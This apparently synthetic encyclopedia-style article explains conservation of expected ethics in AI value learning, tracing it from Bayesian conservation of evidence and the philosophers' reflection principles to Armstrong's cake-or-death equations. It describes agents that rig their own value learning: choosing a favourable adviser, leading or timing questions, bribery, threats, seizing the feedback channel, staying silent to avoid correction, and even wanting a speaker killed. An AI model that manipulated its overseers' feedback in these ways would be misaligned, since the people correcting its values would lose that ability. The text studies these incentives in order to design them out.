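# Conservation of Expected Ethics and Unriggable Reward Learning

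## Agents that learn what to value, and why expected evidence is conserved

Conservation of expected ethics is a condition on artificial agents that learn their values while already acting on them. An agent meets it when nothing the agent can do would change, on average, what it comes to value. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) proposed the condition by analogy with a theorem about ordinary belief. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later called ways of learning "unriggable" if they satisfy a version of it. The theorem is older and much simpler than the condition, and much of the later argument concerns how far the analogy holds.

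### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues explain their terms using the example of a child choosing a career. The child can ask either its mother or its father whether to become a banker or a doctor. Either parent will give a definite answer, which the child will treat as final.

Asking is an *action* and the answer is an *observation*. A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Here a history is complete after one question and one answer, so there are four possible complete histories: the mother says banker, the mother says doctor, the father says banker, or the father says doctor. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action after any history. Here the possible policies are to ask the mother, ask the father, or make some random choice between them.

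An *environment* is a rule giving the probability of each next observation. The child does not know which environment it is in. Both parents might say banker, both might say doctor, or they might disagree in either of two ways. The child's *prior* is the probability it gives to each of these four environments before it asks anyone.

A *reward function* assigns each complete history a number that measures how good it is. (Many authors say *utility function* instead, and here the two terms mean the same thing.) The child is undecided between a reward function that favours banking and one that favours medicine. Armstrong and colleagues suppose that banking is easier to do well at, so a child who ends up with the banking function scores 10 and a child who ends up with the medical one scores 1. The *learning process* connects the parents' answer to the reward function. It is a rule that assigns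 probabilities to reward functions based on a complete history. Under the child's rule, the banking function becomes certain if either parent says "banker".

The last term is *expectation*, which is an average weighted by probability. Suppose the child is sure that its parents disagree, and thinks its mother is three times as likely as its father to favour banking. If it asks its mother, it expects a reward of ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 1 = 7.75. If it asks its father, it expects ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 1 = 3.25. A child that maximises expected reward will therefore ask its mother, although which career is right plays no part in the calculation.

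### Why let an agent learn its values at all

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) collects reasons to think that avoiding the child's predicament by writing the values down in advance would go badly. An instruction to find a cure for cancer without harming the patient still permits a very capable machine to steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Bill Hibbard once suggested training a system to recognise happiness from faces and voices, then having a more intelligent system bring about as much of it as possible. Soares objects that the easiest way to score well would be to manufacture huge numbers of small animatronic faces. Patching the goal does not help much, because if the designers forbid one way of getting a high score, the system still maximises the score and moves to the nearest way they forgot to forbid.

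Soares compares recognising good outcomes with recognising cats. Hardly anyone could write by hand a rule that picks cats out of a video, but engineers can train a system to do it. Perhaps they can train a system to recognise good outcomes too. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already formalised the idea by defining "value learners", agents that learn and maximise a utility function they don't know at the start. The designers must specify what counts as evidence about that function.

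The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates Dewey's proposal with a drone that delivers sandwiches. The customer is either at home or at work, and the drone can find out which for a small penalty. If the drone rates the plan to find out by its present values, which are split evenly between the two addresses, the plan looks like a waste because neither destination seems better. To behave sensibly, the drone has to rate the plan by the utility function it will have *after* it learns where the customer is.

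An agent that learns values needs to consider its future values, but doing so also creates a problem. If it judges everything by its present values, it may resist learning. Soares describes a system that currently likes the animatronic faces, foresees that more training would stop it liking them, and so removes its own ability to be taught. An agent that judges by its future values isn't attached to its present ones, but it has a reason to prefer future values that will be easy to satisfy. Looking ahead is why the drone asks a question, but also why the child picks its mother.

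Armstrong argues that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values when it starts learning. It must have some, since an agent with none would have no motive to do anything, including learn. It can also predict how its programmer would answer the question "Should I do A?" and then decide whether to ask.

It has plenty of other choices. Armstrong lists several for an agent that learns by question and answer:

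- It could take particular questions to particular people.
- It could wait until they were tired, or unusually alert.
- It could word a question ambiguously, or lead the respondent toward an answer.
- It could pick its examples. People react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally much alike. An agent that generalises from simple cases could present whichever one generalises the way it prefers.

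The most extreme ways an agent could influence what it learns to value are bribery, threats, and seizing the channel through which the answers arrive. An earlier post by Armstrong, *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014), adds a subtler method, in which the agent might merely choose the order in which it processes its evidence. Programmers would struggle to notice this, because a clever agent may predict how it will update better than they can.

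All of this depends on the agent learning and acting over the same period. Armstrong and colleagues note that designers usually keep the two apart, so that the system learns a reward function at one stage and optimises for it at another. When one agent does both at once, it treats the human's feedback as something to optimise, like anything else in the world.

### The theorem

This kind of steering doesn't work for a rational agent learning about ordinary facts, and the proof takes four lines. Let h be a hypothesis, and suppose the agent is about to make an observation whose result will be either o or not-o. P(h) is the agent's current probability for h, P′(h) is its probability after the observation, which it does not yet know, and E is the expectation.

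1. E[P′(h)] = P′(h | o) × P(o) + P′(h | not-o) × P(not-o)
2. = P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not-o) × P(not-o)
3. = P(h and o) + P(h and not-o)
4. = P(h)

Line 1 writes out the expectation as two possible future beliefs, each weighted by the chance that the agent will come to hold it. Line 3 uses the definition of conditional probability, and line 4 uses the fact that if h is true, it is true either with o or without it. Only line 2 relies on an assumption about the agent, which is that its belief in h after seeing o will equal the probability it *now* gives to h conditional on o. An agent that updates this way is a Bayesian.

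Eliezer Yudkowsky named the result in a 2007 blog post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Armstrong credits the post with first writing it up in those terms, though the mathematics is standard. LessWrong's reference page of the same title also lists the names "law of total expectation" and "law of iterated expectations". A close relative in philosophy is Bas van Fraassen's 1984 reflection principle, roughly the idea that someone who knows what they will believe later should believe it now.

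For example, an agent might give h a probability of 0.5 and have a test that is right 80% of the time, whether h is true or false. The test is equally likely to come out positive or negative. A positive result raises the agent's probability for h to 0.8 and a negative result lowers it to 0.2, so the average is 0.5, the same as before the test.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the possible rise and fall in belief are unequal. An analyst watches a series of trials that each succeed or fail, and is at first undecided between two hypotheses. One is that the chance of success is exactly one half. The other is that the chance is unknown, with every value equally likely at the outset. After five successes in a row, the analyst gives the unknown-chance hypothesis a probability of 0.84. The sixth trial has a 0.80 probability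 of success, which would raise that figure to 0.90, and a 0.20 probability of failure, which would lower it to 0.60. The average is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84. The possible fall is four times as large as the possible rise but a quarter as likely, so the two cancel. Metodiev and colleagues point out that the expected belief is still 0.84 however far ahead the analyst looks, even after another hundred billion trials.

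Yudkowsky takes his illustration from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. But if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a wicked life must be evidence against it. Yudkowsky concludes that no plan lets a Bayesian expect to end up more confident in a "fixed proposition" than before.

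Suppose the agent would like to believe h and tries to get around this by choosing a witness biased toward yes. The witness says yes 95% of the time when h is true and 70% of the time when h is false. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the agent has an 82.5% chance of hearing yes. But because it knows about the bias, a yes raises its belief only to about 0.58, while a no, which this witness rarely gives, lowers it to about 0.14. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.5.

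### How much a belief can move

A quantity that behaves like this at every step, so that its expected next value always equals its present value, is called a *martingale*. In eighteenth-century France the word referred to betting schemes, such as doubling the stake after every loss, but mathematicians now use it for the fair games those schemes were supposed to beat. A gambler's money in a fair game is a martingale, and so is a Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis. Joseph Doob, who developed much of the theory, described learning as a fair game that people play with nature.

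A Bayesian's belief can move a lot even though its expected change is zero. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads. Her belief starts at 25%. If the tosses come up heads and then tails, it rises to 50% and then falls to zero. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by squaring each change and adding the squares, which gives 5/16 for that sequence. The average over all four possible sequences is 3/16. This equals her starting uncertainty, which they define as the probability of the hypothesis times the probability of its negation (¼ × ¾). They prove that expected movement equals starting uncertainty for any Bayesian who eventually learns the truth. So an agent that expects to find out the answer must expect its belief to move,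 and can calculate how much it will move on average, but cannot predict a net direction. Because the expected change is zero, a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis a 5% probability can become certain of it no more than 5% of the time.

Actual reasoners don't necessarily conserve expected evidence. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by more than three thousand forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that beliefs moved about 20% more than the gain in certainty warranted. Language models have shown a different fault, which is that they tend to drift further toward their initial beliefs as they reason. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a judge model rate how confident other models sounded at the start and end of their reasoning, then tested whether the starting belief predicted the change. It should not if beliefs follow a martingale, but it did across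 the models of that year, on forecasting questions, reviews of academic papers and value-laden questions from a debating forum. Where He and colleagues could check the answers, more drift was associated with lower accuracy.

The theorem uses the agent's own probabilities, which complicates tests of this kind. If a Bayesian agent has a poor model of the world, its beliefs may drift in a direction that a better-informed observer could have predicted, and the agent will still satisfy all four lines of the proof. This hardly matters for the question of motive, since an agent plans with the probabilities it has.

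### From facts to values

An agent that questions a friendly witness and a child who asks their mother both go to the person more likely to give the answer they want. Questioning the witness gains the agent nothing on average, but asking the mother raises the child's chance of ending up with the banking function from ¼ to ¾.

One might reply that the child is just a bad learner, because it takes either parent's word as final. A Bayesian would allow for the mother's leaning, as with any witness. A commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post argued similarly that evidence about values is still evidence, and that an agent that tampers with it only destroys information about what it is supposed to value. Dewey seems to have had a similar hope. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, he held that an agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of one of its candidate utility functions, so long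 as its probabilities over them are well behaved.

Another commenter was less sure, and replied that the argument works if the agent thinks it cannot affect whatever its designers have defined as the true utility function. But an early system might take its values from something like an input field that its programmers fill in, and it may well be able to influence what they type.

In that post, Armstrong wanted an agent that applies conservation of expected evidence to its own values. The theorem holds for a fixed proposition. Is "these are the correct values for this agent" fixed in the same way, so that learning about values follows the same rule as learning about facts?

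## Philosophers on foreseen beliefs and desires, 1984 to 2008

Philosophers had been arguing about a related question for thirty years: how should the opinions a person expects to hold later affect the ones she holds now? The argument began with the reflection principle in Bas van Fraassen's paper "Belief and the Will" (1984). Write P for a person's present probabilities and P′ for her probabilities at some later time. For any proposition A and any number r, the principle is:

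P(A | P′(A) = r) = r

If she supposes that she will later be 80% sure a bridge is safe, then on that supposition she should be 80% sure now. Usually she doesn't know what she will believe later. But if we multiply both sides of van Fraassen's equation by the probability that P′(A) = r, and add up over every possible r, we find that P(A) equals the expected value of P′(A). Her present belief should be the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability. This is the same equation as conservation of expected evidence, but that was a theorem about agents who update as Bayesians, while van Fraassen proposed his principle as a requirement of rationality without assuming that they do.

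### The bookmaker's argument

His reason was that a bookmaker could take money from anyone who broke the principle. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together guarantee her a loss. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses an example from David Christensen that shows how the argument works and why many people distrust it. Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms.

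Suppose a woman knows she will take the drug LSQ tonight, and today gives herself a 1% chance of being able to fly. The bookmaker pays her one cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if she can fly. Tomorrow, because of the drug, she will think the ticket is worth 99 cents and buy it back at that price, losing 98 cents overall. If she is only 50% sure she will take the drug, the bookmaker makes the ticket sale conditional on her taking it and adds a side bet at even odds, in which he pays her 49 cents if she takes the drug and she pays him 49 cents if she doesn't. She then loses 49 cents either way.

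Yet it is hard to see what she has done wrong. To obey the principle, she would have to believe today that she can probably fly, because she is about to take a drug. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, notes that some authors have concluded that Dutch books with bets at different times prove nothing. That conclusion would undermine the defense Bayesians give of *conditioning*, their rule for updating on evidence, which uses almost the same three bets. Van Fraassen (1995) compared the critics' examples to the case of Ulysses, who foresaw losing his judgment when he heard the sirens, and defended the principle again without using Dutch books.

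### When to trust a later self

Some counterexamples involve memory rather than drugs. In one by William Talbott, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that he has spaghetti on 10% of evenings. Under the principle, he should be only 10% confident that he is eating spaghetti, even though the plate is in front of him. In Arntzenius's example, monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains when she arrives. If she goes by the mountains, she can see where she is on the way, but she knows that on arrival she will be only 50% sure she came that way, even though nobody will have altered her memory.

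Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats the later self as an adviser. A person who defers completely to an adviser's judgment should believe what she expects the adviser would believe if the adviser also had her extra evidence. The man with the spaghetti has evidence that his later self will lack, so he can keep believing what he sees.

Briggs gives an exact repair. Suppose a person will learn exactly one of several propositions, B₁ to Bₙ. She must be certain of two things:

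- Whichever B she learns, her later belief in A will equal her present P(A | B).
- Whatever she learns will be true.

Given both, she ends up believing A to degree r exactly when the true B is one for which P(A | B) = r. Her probability for A is r given each such B, so it is also r given that one of them is true. The reflection principle follows, but only for someone who is sure that she will condition on true evidence, knows her own mind, and is sure that conditioning is the right way to update. Jonathan Weisberg had proved a very similar result in 2007. Briggs also credits him with noticing that van Fraassen's later argument confuses the opinions a person might actually reach with the opinions she *thinks* she might reach.

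Few people are certain that they will always condition properly, so Briggs adds a version for those who are not. A person's current degree of belief in A, on the supposition that she will later believe it to degree r, should be r minus the amount by which she expects r to exceed what her evidence supports. For example, a magician is about to report how a coin landed, and will be so persuasive that his listener becomes certain he is right. She now thinks there is a 90% chance that he knows the result and a 10% chance that he is guessing, with even odds of being right. Her current degree of belief in heads, on the supposition that she will become certain of it, should therefore be 95%.

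Briggs argues that the bookmaker's bets expose two different faults, depending on whom he bets against. Someone who fails to condition is incoherent, but someone who merely suspects that she will fail is "self-doubting", and she may have good reason to be. To tell them apart, Briggs holds a person's actual bets fixed and checks whether they would lose money in every possible world, including worlds where she has different beliefs. The LSQ bets would not, because if the woman never takes the drug, she never buys back the ticket, and there are other possible worlds where the bets she did make would have paid off. Anna Mahtani's *Diachronic Dutch Books* examines whether the same reasoning would excuse people who fail to condition. Briggs blocks this with an assumption borrowed from David Lewis, that a person cannot be mistaken about her evidence, so the distinction seems to depend heavily on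 that assumption.

One of Briggs's examples comes close to a change of values. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university where the professors hold that people may choose what to believe, and he expects to come out 90% confident that God exists. Briggs thinks this should raise the agnostic's confidence now if he believes the university would teach him to notice evidence he currently misses, but not if he believes it would only worsen his standards.

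### Desires that one can foresee

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, extended reflection from beliefs to desires. He names his maxim after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing: if a person is rational, she should never be in a position to predict regret about what she decides. Let D(X) be how desirable a person now finds X, all things considered, and D′(X) how desirable she will find it later. Arntzenius sets two conditions side by side:

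- **Belief Reflection:** P(X) = E[P′(X)]
- **Desire Reflection:** D(X) = E[D′(X)]

Violating Desire Reflection can also cost money. Someone with a standing order for orange juice might be willing to pay 10 cents today to have coffee instead the day after tomorrow, while knowing that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change the order back. Arntzenius concedes that she might foresee this and refuse to pay, but he still finds something worrying in desires that predictably reverse.

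His argument needs only *Weak Desire Reflection*, which forbids breaches that come about merely because a person conditions on new evidence. Suppose a friend starts with the same beliefs and utilities as you, then learns something he isn't allowed to tell you, though he can advise you what to do. Arntzenius thinks you should surely take his advice. A later self who differs from you only in having more information is in the same position as the friend.

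He tests theories of rational choice against the weak condition with a version of Newcomb's problem. Mary can take only a closed box, or both that box and another that holds $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in the closed box if he expected her to take only that one, and nothing if he expected her to take both. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that the agent performs it. Mary cares only about dollars, so taking only the closed box is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. She types her choice of only the closed box into a computer.

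Mary sees what is in the closed box before anyone acts on her instruction. By then she isn't quite sure what she typed. If she sees $10, the closed box alone is worth $10 and both boxes together are worth $11. If she sees nothing, the closed box is worth $0 and both together are worth $1. She knew when she chose that, either way, she would later wish she had taken both.

The trouble arises because a Bayesian's probability for an outcome *given an act* need not equal its expected later value, even though her probability for a proposition does. Mary now gives a 90% probability to finding $10 given that she takes only the closed box. Once she has looked inside, that probability will be 100% or 0%. If she initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, the expected later probability is 50%.

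*Causal decision theory* avoids this by considering only what an act would bring about. Its users list the situations they might be in, here a full box or an empty one. They work out what an act would yield in each situation and weight the results by the situations' plain probabilities. Taking both boxes yields $1 more in either situation. New evidence changes only the plain probabilities, and Belief Reflection keeps their averages fixed, so the averages of the desires stay fixed too. Arntzenius shows that this holds whenever the situation and the act together determine the outcome. If they determine only the chances of each outcome, the result holds for anything the person could learn before acting.

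Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee good advice, however. Harry is 90% sure that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. He can bet on the Yankees, to win $1 or lose $2, or on the Red Sox, to win $2 or lose $1. If he divides the possibilities into "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", the Yankees bet has an expected value of 70 cents and the Red Sox bet minus 70 cents. If he instead divides them into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is better by a dollar in both situations, so he makes the bad bet. He would still satisfy Weak Desire Reflection. His mistake is to use situations whose likelihood depends on which bet he makes.

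Arntzenius argues that causal decision theory also violates Piaf's maxim, using an example from Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He values pressing it at 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing at 0. He initially thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. Conditional on pressing, he puts that chance at 90%, and conditional on not pressing, at zero. Once he has decided to press, pressing is therefore worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89 (the paper mistakenly gives −80). If he decides not to press, he becomes sure he isn't a psychopath, and pressing seems worth 10 to him.

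Even in this case, Johnny's expected later desire equals his present one, although he can foresee regret whichever way he decides. His figures imply that he gave himself only about a 1.1% chance of pressing, and 0.011 × (−89) + 0.989 × 10 is roughly 8.9. In Arntzenius's own theory, Johnny gradually adjusts his beliefs about what he will do until he has no reason to adjust them further, and he ends up about 10% confident that he will press.

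Wolfgang Schwarz answered in the 2008 blog post *Desire Reflection* that the condition itself was at fault, because it fails in ordinary cases. Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without a ticket, she has a 0.01% chance of winning because of an administrative error. She should buy one. But if she later learns whether she won and has forgotten whether she bought a ticket, she will hope that she didn't, since whether she won or lost, she would be a dollar richer without having bought one. Schwarz accepts a desire principle in van Fraassen's original conditional form and rejects the averaged one.

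Perhaps the disagreement is about which desires the principle covers. In *Regrets?* (2009), Robert Williams suggests that hope works as evidential decision theory describes and plainly violates Desire Reflection. Why should the desires that guide action be different? In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* (2021), Schwarz distinguishes how welcome some news would be from how worthwhile an act is. He finds it plausible that a person who would prefer one act to another given *every* answer to some question should already prefer it. Arif Ahmed objects with the case of a soldier who should buy armour before a battle, even though the armour would be a waste of money if a time traveller said he would die, and also if she said he would live. Schwarz disagrees, arguing that a soldier who knows he will die, and plans to go without armour, should suspect that armour would have saved him.

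### Carey's comparison

In a comment on *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016), Ryan Carey identified conservation of expected evidence with what philosophers already called Belief Reflection, and conservation of expected ethics, roughly, with what they called Weak Desire Reflection. The equations for belief match, but whether the other pair match depends on why the agent's desires change.

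In Arntzenius's examples, desires change because the agent learns facts. Mary values a dollar the same throughout, and the friend whose advice we should take shares our utilities. Changes of taste also fit this pattern. Someone who likes bananas today and knows that she will like oranges tomorrow satisfies Desire Reflection if she already wants an orange for tomorrow's lunch. Arntzenius mentions, without endorsing it, the view that a person must find a *complete* possible world equally desirable at all times. An agent that learns its values seems to violate this requirement, since it may later rank whole courses of events differently.

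It needn't, if the correct utility function is itself a fact about the world. Suppose the agent gives probability p to u being correct and 1 − p to v. Its present desire for a complete course of events w is p × u(w) + (1 − p) × v(w). If p equals its expected later value, so does this desire. The converse holds whenever u(w) and v(w) differ. Carey's two conditions coincide here only because the agent satisfies Belief Reflection about the proposition "u is correct".

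If there is no such fact and the agent's basic values change, Weak Desire Reflection doesn't apply, because it covers only changes due to evidence. Conservation of expected ethics could still hold. An agent split evenly between u and v could toss a fair coin to decide which to adopt, and the average of its possible later values would equal its current values. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that we can represent a shift from one set of probabilities to several possible later ones as conditioning if and only if a general form of reflection connects them. So we could describe the coin-tosser as learning something, but this wouldn't show that it had discovered which values were correct.

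A reader of Schwarz's 2008 post raised another difficulty. A runner who faces high hurdles today and low ones tomorrow knows that she will soon believe "the hurdles on the track are easy to clear", but she shouldn't believe it yet. Schwarz agreed that reflection makes no sense for propositions that may change from false to true in the meantime. The proposition "u is correct" could change in the same way if it just means that the programmers have approved u.

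Reflection also compares a person's attitudes at two times, whereas conservation of expected ethics compares the results of different actions. The child thinks its mother is 75% likely to say "banker" and its father 25% likely. If it has already decided to ask its mother, it can assign a 75% probability to banking turning out to be the right career, and its expected later probability will also be 75%. This satisfies Belief Reflection, even though both probabilities would have been 25% if the child had decided to ask its father. The child makes the same mistake Harry made with "I win my bet", because it treats something that depends on its own actions as a fixed fact.

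## Conservation of expected ethics, stated in 2015

The child who picks its mother is choosing its future values by choosing whom to ask. In January 2015, Armstrong published a condition meant to rule this out, in the papers of a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* reaches the condition in three numbered equations. The first is a rule for choosing actions, and the other two limit how an agent's values may depend on its actions.

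### The rule for choosing

An agent has a set U of candidate utility functions and is unsure which is correct. C(u) is the claim that u is correct. A *world* w is a complete course of events, including everything the agent does and hears. P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is correct given w, and for each world these probabilities must sum to 1 over U.

Armstrong uses "correct" without assuming that there is a true morality. He counts as a moral fact any fact that the designers have programmed the agent to treat as relevant to its values, so P(C(u) | w) only describes how the agent's values respond to what happens. Dewey's note *Value loading*, first written for the wiki of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of an AI that trusts its programmers completely. The utility function that prefers cake has probability 1 in a world where they have said that cake is better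 than death, and probability 0 in a world where they have said the opposite. A less trusting agent might remain unsure of its values even after seeing all the evidence there is.

Given its evidence so far, e, the agent picks the action a that maximises this sum:

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w) ]  (equation 1)

The inner sum scores each world by adding up the values u(w) that the candidates assign to it, each weighted by the probability that the candidate is correct *in that world*. The outer sum averages these scores, weighting each world by P(w | e, a), the probability that the agent will end up there if it takes action a.

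The rule comes from Dewey's note. A world includes the agent's later actions, which depend on the values it will have by then. Dewey compares this to chess, where the worth of a move depends on the moves that follow it. He also lists questions the formula leaves open, including how to add up different utility functions and whether "correct" should mean true or merely believed by humans.

The last term's dependence on w matters, as Armstrong shows with an example named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, "Cake or death". An agent assigns equal probability to two utility functions. One gives a point for every cake it bakes, and the other gives a point for every death it causes. The agent can either bake one cake or kill three people. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is right, and the answer will make it certain.

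Suppose the agent thinks the two answers equally likely, and its designers have replaced P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability of u given the agent's evidence and action. This probability is 0.5 whatever the programmer says later. The agent therefore rates the cake it would bake after hearing "cake" at 0.5, and the three deaths it would cause after hearing "death" at 1.5, so asking is worth the average, 1. Killing three people without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. It makes the same mistake as the sandwich drone, judging its later actions by its current values.

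Equation 1 corrects this. *Cake, or death!*, posted on LessWrong no later than October 2012, works out the result. The cake now scores 1 in the world where the programmer says "cake", and the deaths score 3 in the world where the programmer says "death". Asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so the agent asks.

### A predictable answer

Now suppose the agent has inferred from its observations that the programmer would say "cake", and everything else is unchanged. If it asks, it will value only cake and will bake one, so asking is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and it kills three people, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. An agent that follows equation 1 exactly will therefore stay silent and kill three people, although it knows that the programmer would have called this wrong.

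Armstrong likens this to plausible deniability. The agent can also have the opposite incentive. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 to get someone to say "cake". He adds in a footnote that this sacrifice could include "some very painful impacts on humanity".

*Cake, or death!* blames a badly designed P(C(u) | w). The agent's values respond to the programmer's answer, but not to knowledge of what that answer would be. Armstrong asks that values follow the rule that already holds for a Bayesian's beliefs:

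E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u)), for every u in U and every action a  (equation 2)

The left side is the probability that the agent expects to assign to u being correct after taking action a, and the right side is the probability it assigns now. This is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, which had already appeared in the 2012 post as "conservation of expected correctness".

The silent agent violates equation 2. Its expected probability that cake is correct is 1 if it asks and 0.5 if it doesn't, and the single number on the right side of the equation can't equal both. To satisfy the equation, an agent that is certain it would hear "cake" must already be certain that cake is correct. Three deaths are then worth 0 to it and one cake is worth 1, whether or not it asks.

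An agent that obeys equation 2 can still learn. If it thinks the two answers equally likely, asking will move its probability for cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, and the average stays at 0.5. The equation also affects whether the agent asks when it is only fairly sure what the programmer will say. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the answer would be "cake". Asking is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the agent's values stay evenly split until it asks, killing three people without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it obeys equation 2, it already gives cake a probability of 0.8. Without asking, baking a cake is worth 0.8 and killing three people is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Asking is worth more than either because the answer might save the agent from a mistake, so it asks.

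The strength of these incentives depends on how the designers scale the two utility functions. If they gave one point to the best result available under each function, whether one cake or three deaths, staying silent would be worth only 0.5 and the agent would ask. But Equation 2 would still fail, and the agent would have a bad reason for asking, namely that it scores better once it is sure of its values.

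In a June 2014 post, Armstrong had worried that equation 2 privileges inaction. If P(C(u)) is the agent's probability when it carries on as before, the equation treats inaction as the baseline for every other action, although inaction is an action too. He preferred to require that the expected probability of C(u) be the same for every action. The two versions agree if P(C(u)) is an average over everything the agent might do.

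### Statements that mix facts and values

Armstrong then shows that an agent can satisfy equation 2 and still prefer not to learn something. This time the agent can make three of one thing (the easy option) but only one of the other, and it doesn't yet know which is which. Someone will tell it which option is easy before it acts. Its values are evenly split between the two, so it plans to make three of the easy one and expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

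Suppose the agent expects that, if it asks about its values, a reliable source will say the moral option is the hard one. Once it finds out which option is hard, it will know that option is also the right one and will make one unit of it. Asking therefore lowers its expected utility to 1, which gives it a reason not to ask. If it instead expected to hear that the moral option was the easy one, its expected utility from asking would be 3, and it would have a strong reason to ask.

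The case treats cake and death exactly alike. Whatever the agent does, its expected probability that cake is correct remains 0.5, so equation 2 holds. What the source's reply changes is the connection between the agent's values and the facts:

| | Probability that cake is correct | The same, if cake is easy | The same, if death is easy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't ask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
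| It hears that the moral option is the hard one | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It hears that the moral option is the easy one | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Equation 2 concerns only the first column of probabilities. Armstrong extends it to the others by demanding the same conservation given any fact h:

E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h), for every u, every action a and every fact h  (equation 3)

Equation 2 is the special case in which h is trivially true. To see how the new condition removes the incentive, let h be "death is easy". If the agent asks, it will be certain, given h, that death is wrong. Equation 3 requires it to be equally certain of this, given h, if it doesn't ask. So whether or not it asks, it will bake one cake when it finds out that death is easy. The same holds for "cake is easy", with cake and death swapped. Not asking is therefore now worth 1, the same as asking.

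Armstrong had found this problem in June 2014, using an example in which an agent merely overhears something. The agent has one attempt at producing a cake or a death. The easy task always succeeds and the hard one succeeds 10% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It picks at random, succeeds with probability 0.55, and so expects a utility of 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. Then it overhears someone it trusts say that the hard task is the moral one. Its expected utility can no longer exceed 0.1, even if it learns everything else. Armstrong remarked that the agent would much prefer to have manipulated or murdered the speaker.

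### Why ordinary conservation of evidence does not suffice

A reader of that post replied that the agent would not want this. Suppose an AI knows that some action will yield a utility of either 0.1 or 1, with even odds, and a trustworthy person tells it that the figure is 0.1. The news is disappointing, but the AI has no reason to wish it had killed the person, because the action would have yielded 0.1 anyway. The reader thought that ordinary conservation of expected evidence already ruled out the behaviour Armstrong was worried about.

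Armstrong answered with the example of a child who wants a cookie. The child knows its mother would say that taking one is wrong, but it will consider this wrong only after she says so. So it takes the cookie without asking her.

The reader's comparison fails in the cake example. If the AI kills the person who brought bad news, the action still yields 0.1. But if the cake-or-death agent avoids asking, it changes how the results of its actions are scored. Three deaths score 1.5 if it never asked and 0 if the programmer said "cake".

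A commenter on Dewey's note had noticed that equation 1 permits this because its inner sum depends only on w, so the sum is one utility function written in a complicated way. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same observation about Dewey's 2011 proposal. An agent that maximises such a function can be a flawless Bayesian. It correctly predicts what the programmer would say, and that it will score more if the programmer never gets to say it.

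Armstrong accepted this a few days after the exchange, in a post written to clear up the confusion. The child could be perfectly rational, he wrote, if it values leaving the cookie at 0, taking it before anyone has forbidden it at 1, and taking it after a parent has forbidden it at −1. These are legitimate preferences over courses of events. They just aren't what anyone has in mind when they talk about learning values, because they make the wrongness of taking the cookie depend on whether the child asked. Conservation of expected ethics is therefore a further demand on the agent, which would hold automatically if morality were "real and objective" but which designers must otherwise impose, since a Bayesian's expectations can change with its actions whenever the thing it is predicting depends on them. (The cookie is not an ideal example. As readers pointed out, openly defying a parent may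 be a separate offence, and then a child has a perfectly good reason to prefer taking the cookie before asking.)

Another reader suggested a way out in the comments on *Cake, or death!*: let a "world" specify what would happen under each strategy the agent might follow, not only what does happen. An agent that never asks could then still be in a world where the programmer *would* say "cake", and P(C(u) | w) could depend on that. This does seem to remove the problem, but only because the designers have tied the agent's values to something it can't change by keeping quiet. They would still have to decide which imaginary conversation counts. A second reader noted that this choice gets harder with several advisers, since no single answer then carries over to the case where the agent asks nobody.

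### An agent that does not fear to learn

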